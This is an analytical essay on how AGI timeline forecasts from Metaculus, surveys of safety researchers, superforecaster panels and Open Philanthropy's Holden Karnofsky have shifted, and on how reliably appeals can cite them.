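The Metaculus date for weak AGI has both risen and fallen since 2020, although people often describe the forecasts as falling steadily. The Decoder, for example, reported in 2023 that the date had moved almost 25 years earlier since early 2020. That is correct, but the early 2020 figure came from about 20 people. In August 2020, the date was 2032. It then rose by 15 years, and was 2033 in April 2022, after the famous drop.

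The forecast on the AGI question also moved later through 2021. It then moved from 2057 in early 2022 to the early 2030s by the spring of 2023, which accounts for nearly all of its shift toward earlier dates. It has stayed between 2030 and 2033 since then. The July 2026 forecast was earlier than that of February 2026 but no earlier than that of February 2025, so whether a 2026 appeal could correctly cite Metaculus as evidence that forecasts were still moving earlier depended on which dates it compared.

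Users who extended the trend in a straight line got dates that were too early. Under Leong's 2023 post, one user fitted a line to all the AGI forecasts up to then and found that the predicted date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the same user got 31 October 2023. The question was still open in October 2026.

During 2025 both dates moved later. Part of any such movement is automatic. In February 2025, forecasters put a 25% chance on AGI arriving by October 2026. If that month passes without AGI and nothing else changes, the remaining 75% becomes the whole, and the new median falls where the old forecast reached

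$$0.25 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.75 = 0.625.$$

That point lay between April 2030 and April 2038. A median can thus move years later without anyone becoming more pessimistic about progress. But this explains little of the change between February and August 2025, when the median moved 27 months later, because six months is too short for much of the probability to expire. Existing forecasters changed their minds, or the 242 people who joined in those months expected AGI later than they did. By July 2026 the median had returned to 2030, so forecasters had become more optimistic about progress than the passage of time alone would imply.

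The time left until Metaculus's forecast date for AGI is a better guide to how urgent AGI seemed than the date itself. In 2023 the forecast date was about eight and a half years away, and in July 2026 it was a little over four years away.

### April 2022: changed minds or new arrivals

For about a year before April 2022, the forecast for the weak AGI question had hovered in the 2040s. It fell to 2036 by 12 April and 2033 by 18 April, which *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* called the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. Leong treated the drop as a reason to speed up AI safety work, and others soon made appeals in response to it too.

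New models are the obvious explanation. OpenAI had just shown DALL-E 2, which makes images from descriptions, and Google had shown PaLM, a large language model. A DeepMind paper introduced Chinchilla, whose results indicated that companies could train better models with the same computing power.

*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* doubted that this was enough. None of the three looked like a bigger step than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and the previous decade had produced four or five equally exciting advances. Yet forecasters had cut the expected wait from 20 years to 10. Chinchilla gives some reason to expect faster progress, since it made existing hardware more useful, but it is harder to see why forecasters who had already seen GPT-3 should halve their estimates because of it.

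*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* gave a second possible explanation, an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because those around them hold it, and others then count them as further evidence for it. In early April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, had announced on the forum LessWrong that he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The announcement contained little new information about dates, but it frightened many readers, and many of Metaculus' AI forecasters read LessWrong.

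Basil Halperin, commenting under Leong's 2022 post, found that the number of forecasters had also grown, from 284 to 354 in a month. He asked whether earlier forecasters had revised their dates or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined. In a market with real money, a newcomer's bet is as informative as a longtime participant's, but on Metaculus the shift in the forecast might reflect only a change in who was forecasting.

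Because recent forecasts get more weight, new forecasters could plausibly account for the drop. If the 70 new forecasts were also the 70 most recent, they held about seven-eighths of the total weight and could have produced the whole drop even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind. That share is an upper limit, because revised forecasts also count as recent.

Metaculus' records could show what caused the drop. The simplest test is to compare the original 284 people's forecasts before and after it. If their median stayed in the 2040s, the newcomers caused the drop, and if it fell by a decade, the original forecasters changed their minds. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* offers a more precise method, which measures how far each forecast moves the community prediction. Adding up these movements separately for first-time and returning forecasters would show how many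 years of the drop came from each group.

Even the returning forecasters may not have reacted independently. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, one user admits to revising neglected forecasts when a question reaches the front page, usually toward the crowd's forecast.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that newcomers don't fully explain the early date. One is Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). The answer was June 2030, earlier than the crowd's April figure. The question opened before the harder AGI question existed, so it presumably concerned the weak one. It doesn't give the same forecasters' predictions from March, but it makes it unlikely that inexperienced users alone were keeping the date early.

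The date also never rebounded. It stood at 2028 by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. A passing panic would probably have faded by then, although its effect can last for a while if forecasters don't revisit their forecasts. Most likely, the newcomers sped up the fall and experienced forecasters reached similar dates within months.

### Shared reading and shared errors

A matching Metaculus date is weaker support for an organization's date if the forecasters got their views from the organization, or if both got them from the same forum posts, because the two dates are then not independent.

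Metaculus has links to the AI safety community. Anthony Aguirre, one of Metaculus's two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Metaculus lists both AI and effective altruism, the charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work, among its main subjects. A LessWrong debate between the safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano also moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points.

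Other forecasters were influenced too. Hadshar quotes the written reasoning of superforecaster teams in a 2022 tournament. One team noted the recent drop on Metaculus, cited the timelines of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, both then at Open Philanthropy, and suggested deferring somewhat to people who had studied the question for longer. If Open Philanthropy, Metaculus and that team later roughly agreed, they would not be three fully independent sources.

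As with the surveys, averaging doesn't remove errors that forecasters share, which Metaculus itself acknowledges. The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each forecaster's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $N$ forecasts then has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}.$$

The average of 1,800 independent forecasts would be about 42 times as accurate as a typical individual forecast. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the average would be less than twice as accurate as a typical forecast, and recruiting another 10,000 people from the same forums would barely help.

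Advocates and forecasters who read the same material may agree because both are responding to the same good evidence. Metaculus users also don't simply adopt the alarm on LessWrong. They moved the weak AGI date 15 years later between August 2020 and October 2021, and moved the AGI date later again in 2025. Agreement with Metaculus is therefore some evidence for a timeline claim, but weaker evidence than agreement with a group whose members had never read the safety literature.

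### How far scoring disciplines the forecasts

Metaculus' defenders reply that it scores forecasts, so a forecaster who repeats a fashionable date will lose points if it is wrong. People who answer surveys or write appeals face no such penalty.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. For example, someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six averages −0.45 by giving the true chance of about 17%, but −0.54 by giving 5% and −0.50 by giving 30%. For questions about dates, the score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true date.

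The reward for an accurate forecast on the AGI question is very small. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero, because otherwise users could gain by distorting their early forecasts. The AGI question is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199, so if AGI arrives in November 2030, the question will have been open for less than 6% of its scheduled life. The best possible score for a question of this type is 183, so a user whose forecast was perfect from the first day would end up with about 10, which is below the average score of 13 across questions of this type.

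Forecasters still do best under this rule by reporting what they believe, but careful work adds almost nothing to their scores, and they get no feedback until the question resolves. Those who expect AGI to end the world have even less reason to think about their scores.

Some of the forecasts are inconsistent with each other, as one might expect when forecasters lose little by being wrong. In 2023 a commenter under Leong's post pointed out that users expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, 42.6 months after weak AGI. Since weak AGI was forecast for January 2026, that implied superintelligence in the middle of 2029, more than two years before the forecast date for AGI. In July 2026 the corresponding dates were January 2030 for superintelligence and November 2030 for AGI. Different people answer each question, and adding medians is not exact, so the smaller gap in 2026 may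 mean little, but the 2023 gap is harder to explain this way.

Metaculus' good record on other questions may not make up for weak incentives on questions about AGI. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares community predictions with simple rules on yes-or-no questions, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.127 over all questions and a worse 0.210 on those about AI. AI questions may be harder, but a writer who cites Metaculus' general accuracy in support of its AGI date is relying on a record built mostly on other subjects.

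These questions also cover shorter periods than AGI forecasts do. In the discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one commenter objects that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to work over such long periods, especially for an event with no precedent. Another replies that Metaculus should be compared with the alternatives, and that on an unfamiliar subject it deserves more trust than a Twitter feed or a newspaper opinion piece. This argument gives a donor with no expertise a good reason to look at the Metaculus date, but it gives a safety organization little reason to present that date as confirmation of its own.

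## Surveys of safety researchers and panels of superforecasters

When a safety organization tells donors that AGI is near, readers may assume that the whole safety field shares its timeline. Surveys of safety researchers show whether it does, but they aren't an independent check on the timeline itself, because respondents often work for the same organizations that write the appeals. Superforecasters are closer to an independent check, since they earned their reputations on other subjects.

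### What safety leaders expected in 2026

The best figures for the field come from a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. Shortly before the summit, the organizers asked attendees about risk, timelines and funding priorities, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

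The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. Like AI Impacts, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Respondents could also give the year by which they saw a 25% chance, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030.

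Thirteen of the 59 respondents (22%) gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030, and 73% did so by 2035. The 22% is a share of respondents, not a probability. An appeal that spring which said AGI would *probably* arrive by 2030 gave it higher odds than nearly four-fifths of these leaders did. One that gave a 25% chance by 2030 matched their median estimate.

The Metaculus median on the AGI question that month was almost the same, April 2033. The summit's definition is probably more demanding, since it covers most physical jobs as well as desk work. If so, the leaders' timeline is somewhat shorter than the dates alone suggest. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for desk work alone, and one put the difference at one to three years.

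The leaders also agreed unusually closely with each other. Half of their 50% years fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, with the questions on tasks and occupations pooled, the middle half of the answers ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. About three-quarters of the AI researchers therefore gave a later year than any of the safety leaders, although the researchers were surveyed two years earlier and asked about a harder event.

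Readers of the published results objected to the choice of respondents. One critic said the attendees were heavily selected for holding the views of a few connected organizations, and guessed that they represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The critic also complained that the organizers had promoted memos by prominent people, then polled the attendees and presented the result as a consensus among the field's leaders.

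An organizer agreed that the event selected for certain views, which seemed reasonable for a meeting about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them.

The complaint about memos is mainly relevant to the funding questions, because the disputed memos argued for more work on people using AI to seize power. Who was invited matters more for the dates. Another commenter listed five groups that care about existential risk but are outside that circle of organizations, including academic machine-learning researchers and the movement to pause AI. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. Fuller representation could have moved the median either way, since academics might have given later dates and pause campaigners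 earlier ones.

### Earlier surveys of the safety field

Most earlier surveys of safety researchers can't be used to check timeline claims, in some cases because they asked only about risk. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a 2021 survey in which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organizations, asked 44 researchers how likely AI was to ruin humanity's future. It also reports risk figures from a similar survey of 75 researchers. Neither set of figures shows when researchers expected AGI, since a researcher may expect it in 2080 and still think it very dangerous.

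The two surveys show how much the results depend on who takes part. The median risk was 30% on one of Bensinger's questions and 10% on a broader question in the other survey. Among people who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The MIRI staff had a median of 70%, but they don't account for the whole difference, because respondents from other named organizations had a median of 26%.

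In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one researcher recalled being uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey, for fear of making the community look weird. The researcher had also noticed giving lower chances of transformative AI within ten years to people whom a high number might put off. If this is common, some organizations' public dates are later than the dates their staff privately expect.

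Another survey did ask for dates, but its results were hard to cite. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports that the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people knowledgeable about AI governance to take part in October and November 2022. It received 107 responses, including estimates of when transformative AI would arrive. MichaelA and MaxRa left the results out of their public post and shared them in a folder on request, with rules about further sharing. They later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the rules.

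In 2023 Justen, Base and Li helped survey safety experts for a meeting of effective altruism organizers. They invited 54 experts, and 19 answered. They asked whether the field should "sprint", spending its resources quickly over the next year or two. About eight respondents preferred a steadier pace because they expected their work to matter as much for another five to ten years, while about five thought the next year or two were especially important. Short timelines were only one of the reasons people gave for sprinting, so the answers can't be converted into timeline estimates.

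Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) is more informative. They recruited about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, nearly all through a post on LessWrong. Respondents rated how much they agreed that AGI would arrive within five years, then predicted how the rest of the community would answer. Most did not expect AGI that soon, but they wrongly thought their colleagues did.

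A five-point agreement scale gives no median year, and people who answer a LessWrong post may not be typical of the field. Still, the mistake matters to anyone who writes appeals, because a writer who relied on a general impression of safety researchers' views in 2024 would probably have given an earlier date than the researchers did, without meaning to exaggerate. This may be because the people with the shortest timelines talk about them most.

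A January 2011 entry in *Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of historical predictions, may refer to a much older predecessor. It gives 2050 next to the name of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk.

### Superforecasters before and after ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months they forecast catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them, first alone and then in teams that had to write out their reasons. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results on AI. The forecasters stopped revising these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

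The main question asked when a single system would pass four tests much like those on Metaculus: the two-hour Turing test, the broad test of knowledge, the programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Only some of the participants answered it:

| Group | People answering | 5% year | 50% year | 95% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
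| AI experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

The superforecasters' date of 2060 was late even compared with other 2022 forecasts. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus users gave 2040 for the AGI question, which adds harder requirements such as assembling the model car, so the superforecasters' date was at least 20 years later. AI researchers surveyed that summer also gave 2060, but for HLMI, a more demanding event.

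The Institute could not wait until 2060 to reward good forecasts, so it used *reciprocal scoring*, which pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This encourages careful work, but it may also encourage people to move toward the answer they expect from others. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%. The spread among the AI experts, who had the same incentive, grew by 35%, but there were only nine of them, so one stubborn forecaster could have caused the increase.

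The superforecasters' other answers are not very consistent. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading writer on AI risk, would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. A straight line between those estimates gives about 42% by 2070. But in a survey after the tournament, without rewards or discussion, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%.

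That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. The stricter definition explains some of the drop. But 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only 26% had given it even odds of arriving by 2070. Hadshar concludes the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. A writer could have cited the same group to support 2060 or a date long after 2070.

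People who doubt early dates still cite superforecasters. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, for example, used their forecasts to discount the predictions of AI company chiefs. But the superforecasters made these forecasts before ChatGPT, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill at short-range political questions carries over to forecasting technology decades away.

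Samotsvety (2023), another group with a strong record, gave much earlier dates less than three months after the tournament closed. It put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041 and 81% by 2100. Epoch AI's slightly different figures for the group probably result from Epoch's curve-fitting. The forecasters defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. They told each other to apply the definition in spirit, not to the letter.

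Only eight people gave numbers, and 2041 is the mean of their individual medians. Two of those medians, 2050 and 2060, raise the mean. The other six range from 2034 to 2039, and the median of all eight is 2038.

Samotsvety had also quickly raised its estimate from its previous public figure of a 32% chance by late 2042. The group attributed the increase to more time spent on the question, experience with the latest AI systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks about investing more in OpenAI. Some members still gave substantial weight to more sceptical estimates based on general statistical rules about how often unprecedented events happen, but the group as a whole now relied more on imagining AI progress year by year.

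Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters both had excellent records on short-range questions, so forecasting skill can't explain why their forecasts were so far apart. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts probably explains part of the gap, and differences in who took part may explain the rest. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read a long report on the danger of power-seeking AI, and the group warned that members who found AI important might have chosen to join. One contributor, Eli Lifland, later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

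### LEAP's dates and the condition attached to them

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel monthly through 2028. The panel started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and people who work on AI policy.

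LEAP's first published AGI dates came from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor would cost.

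The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would exist by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is therefore not the year by which experts thought AGI as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To put that back, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

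| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches

$$\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 0.625,$$

which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly over those years, the experts' unconditional median is about 2057. For the superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is 40%, so their unconditional median is also some years later than the published one.

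The calculation is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Combining each person's two answers before taking the median would be better. But correcting for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 always moves the date later, and the shift can be large. If the experts had given AGI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, the same conditional median of 2050 would have implied an unconditional median at the end of the century.

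With the condition removed, the experts on LEAP gave a 50% probability of AGI by 2057, about 24 years later than the 2033 given by leaders at the summit two months earlier. At 25% probability, the dates were 2042 and 2030, about 12 years apart. Neither definition of AGI is clearly harder to meet. The summit's covers physical jobs, while LEAP's requires top-tier performance in every desk occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it. The different definitions could account for several years of the gap but are unlikely to account for most of it.

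By the end of the year, the forecasting group Sentinel had a far earlier forecast than LEAP. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Superhuman AI is a more demanding milestone than AGI, but Sentinel's new date, if it is a median, is also earlier than the median for AGI among Metaculus users, which was November 2030 in July.

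### Forecasting the panel instead of the event

LEAP asked its members for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, rather than asking directly whether it would exist. The answers can differ, because a panel can miss AGI when it arrives or announce it too early. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so an answer about 2050 concerns a vote that probably won't take place.

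The Institute had already had difficulty with this kind of question. Its first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The Institute's report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

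Critics pointed out that the experts had predicted a share of votes. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. Nor does the predicted share reveal what the forecaster expects to happen. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is

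$$0.23\times 0.9 + 0.77\times 0.2 \approx 0.36,$$

so the expert should answer 36%.

By early December 2025 the Institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. Even after this correction, readers couldn't tell what the experts believed, because some had evidently misread the question. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

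Staff at the Institute defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the panel's votes can be counted, so the Institute can score the forecasts. They said that asking how the panel will vote also gets useful answers from people who would call progress rapid whatever happened. One staff member added that the criticism did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

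These reasons justify including such a question, but not reporting the answers as probabilities of the event. A writer who told donors in November 2025 that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 would have quoted the Institute accurately but misstated what the experts had said.

The 2026 question on AGI partly fixed the problem, since forecasters gave a probability instead of a share of votes. Their answers still depended on the panel's judgment, but that matters less when an event is likely. Suppose a panel majority has a 90% chance of recognizing AGI if it exists by 2100 and a 20% chance of declaring it by mistake if it doesn't. A forecaster who thought AGI had an 86% chance of existing by 2100 would then answer 80%. For LEAP's AGI date, forgetting the condition probably causes a bigger error than relying on the panel's judgment.

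### Who joins the field and who sits on the panels

People who expect AGI in the 2080s have little reason to leave another career for AI safety now, and less reason to stay and lead an organization. Some who worry about AI but doubt that AGI is near call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The safety leaders' median would therefore be earlier than the average informed person's even if nobody in the field had misjudged the evidence.

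Selection is one possible explanation, and another is that people in the field follow AI closely. General panels may err in the other direction if their members have less time for it. An economist or a political forecaster, for example, may have tried last year's AI systems but not this year's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that LEAP's members underestimated near-term progress on AI benchmarks.

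In LEAP's first three surveys, the members who work most closely with AI did not expect faster progress than the others, which is some evidence that inattention did not make LEAP's dates late. The Institute compared computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists with each other on every question about AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, little more than chance would produce. But profession is a crude measure of attention, and economists who agree to monthly surveys about AI probably follow it more closely than most economists.

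The 2022 tournament also gives some evidence that knowledge of AI doesn't fully explain the experts' timelines. Its AI experts gave 2046, but so did the experts as a whole, most of whom specialized in other subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. Many of these experts shared an interest in catastrophe and had perhaps read the same things.

Asking people for their timelines before they enter the safety field and again a few years later would give better evidence. If newcomers already have short timelines, selection explains much of the gap. If their timelines shorten after they join, they are responding to something they learn there, either good evidence or their colleagues' opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) took a related approach to beliefs about risk, asking 111 AI experts how well they knew safety research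 and how particular arguments changed their views, and the same design would work for timelines.

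## Open Philanthropy's case for AI risk, 2016 and 2021

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year. Holden Karnofsky justified the decision with a probability for 2036, and in 2021 he gave a fuller set of probabilities in a series on his own blog. Because Open Philanthropy gives money away, Karnofsky had no fundraising motive to name an early date, but he was trying to persuade readers that the cause deserved money and attention.

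### The claim of May 2016

In 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* said only that it was plausible that AI would do many or all human cognitive tasks "some time this century". A year later, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) saw a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within 20 years, which he put at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would yield a probability of 10% or more, and highly confident it would yield 1% or more.

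Transformative AI, in his rough definition, is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
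- It could drive such a transition directly, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon.

Karnofsky meant the 10% as a real estimate, not as a way of saying that nobody could rule the event out. For comparison, he gave lab-grown meat a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer.

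Karnofsky based most of the estimate on conversations with Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who were his friends. They and three others were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more advances as general as deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, might be enough. Together, the views of the people working on the list implied a chance of 10% or more.

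Karnofsky admitted that an outsider could not check any of this. He had not published the list, and the conversations were private. His second essay of that spring, also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the risk of an "echo chamber". To guard against it, Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it didn't know well, and held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

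### Researchers' forecasts from the same spring

AI Impacts ran its first survey from 3 May to 28 June 2016, and Karnofsky's essay came out three days after it began. He could not have cited the results, which became public only in May 2017, in the first version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* But because the survey and the essay date from the same time, the survey is a very good test of whether he expected advanced AI sooner than researchers did.

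Karnofsky relied on a survey described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). It asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the group Karnofsky considered most useful, the median date for a 10% chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. His own date for a 10% chance was 2036, later than either, even though he was forecasting an event he considered mostly easier to achieve. He reported both survey dates but warned that the experts had probably answered off the cuff and might be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

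Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in the journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, print no probability of HLMI by 2036, but two points on their averaged curve are enough to estimate it. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A straight line between those points reaches

$$10\% + \frac{20-9}{45-9}\times 40\% \approx 22\%$$

after 20 years. A gamma curve through the same points gives 24%, and Karnofsky himself later read the survey as implying about 20%.

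The survey's other question, on full automation of labor (FAOL), produced much lower probabilities. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also reports the plain median answers to both questions, before any curve-fitting:

| Forecast from 2016 | Chance by 2036 | Year of 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 20–24% | 2025 |
| HLMI, median answers | 10% | 2031 |
| FAOL, averaged curves | 10% | 2036 |
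| FAOL, median answers | 0.01% | 2066 |
| Karnofsky, transformative AI | at least 10% | 2036 or earlier |

(In the rows of median answers, the first column comes from the fixed-years half of the respondents and the second from the fixed-probabilities half.)

Karnofsky's forecast was at least 10 percentage points lower than the survey's headline result, or 11 years later. The difference in definitions strengthens this comparison. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also do most jobs at or below the cost of human workers, so HLMI would almost certainly count as transformative AI. Transformative AI could also arrive without HLMI. Researchers who gave HLMI a 20% chance should therefore have given transformative AI at least that much.

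The words "at least" also weaken the verdict. A minimum of 10% is consistent with a best guess of 25%, so Karnofsky may have privately expected transformative AI as early as the researchers did, or earlier. But he claimed less than they did, and anyone who accepted the survey's averaged HLMI forecast had to accept his claim too.

The median answer on full automation of labor (FAOL) is the only estimate far below Karnofsky's, by a factor of a thousand. That question required the automation of every occupation, whereas transformative AI could require automating only about half of them. Respondents to the same survey put the chance of automating truck driving within 20 years at 75% and retail sales at 60%, so a tiny probability for the very last occupation is weak evidence about how soon the first half could be automated.

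The answers about AI researchers are a better reason to think Karnofsky expected transformative AI sooner than respondents did. The median respondent gave a 1% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job within 20 years. Asked instead how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, the median respondent said 25. If other sciences are about as hard to automate, respondents gave the scientific route to transformative AI a lower chance by 2036 than Karnofsky gave all routes combined, though they may have thought the other routes likely enough to make up the difference.

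Karnofsky had written that he would think about the question "quite differently" if surveys gave a much later year for a 10% chance. The new results, published in 2017, gave 2025 for HLMI, only a year later than the 2024 he had cited. A reader who preferred the FAOL medians could have replied that 2066 was the kind of later date he meant. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the survey, but the wide spread of answers hardly suggests that its funding biased the results in its favor.

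### Why 10% was enough

The case for spending did not depend on AI arriving soon. In the second essay, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He argued that the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's other causes that they more than made up for the work having only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that work on AI risk would do 1,000 times as much good as the next-best cause if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and no good otherwise. At a 10% chance of arrival by then, the work's expected good is 100 times that of the next-best cause, and at 20% it is 200 times. AI risk ranks first either way, so a funder who reasons like this gains almost nothing by claiming 20% instead of 10%, and the higher figure would be harder to defend.

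The probability had to be more than a token one. Karnofsky had earlier argued against "Pascal's Mugging", meaning arguments that multiply a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous payoff. If he had thought the chance within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but with a lower priority. Twenty years was "urgent" by a philanthropist's standards because funding can take that long to build up a research field.

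Karnofsky also had a reason to avoid startling dates. He believed that the media had already exaggerated the risks, and he feared that more alarm would lead to premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile to the subject. On its public page about the cause, Open Philanthropy gave no number and called confident forecasts "difficult or impossible". In a later note on the meaning of "transformative", it repeated the figure of at least 10% by 2036 and described the view behind that figure as "very contentious".

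Events can barely test such a modest claim. Someone who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 would mostly expect it not to, and its arrival by then would also be consistent with "at least 10%".

### *The Most Important Century*

In 2021 Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote the series *The Most Important Century* to persuade a wider audience that AI could make this century the most consequential in history. In one of its essays, *AI Timelines*, he estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

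In 2021, Karnofsky was forecasting a slightly different event than in 2016. He mainly meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which is close to the first of his three 2016 conditions.

The probability given for 2036 was "more than 10%" in both 2016 and 2021, although five of the twenty years had passed. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over twenty years and nothing happens in the first five, the chance for the remaining fifteen is a little under 8%. Repeating the figure therefore implied that he expected slightly faster progress than before, if both figures were close to his real estimates. But both were minimums, so his actual view could have moved a long way in either direction without changing the published number.

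Unlike most people who make a public case for AI risk, Karnofsky printed the competing forecasts beside his own:

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| 2016 survey, HLMI | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
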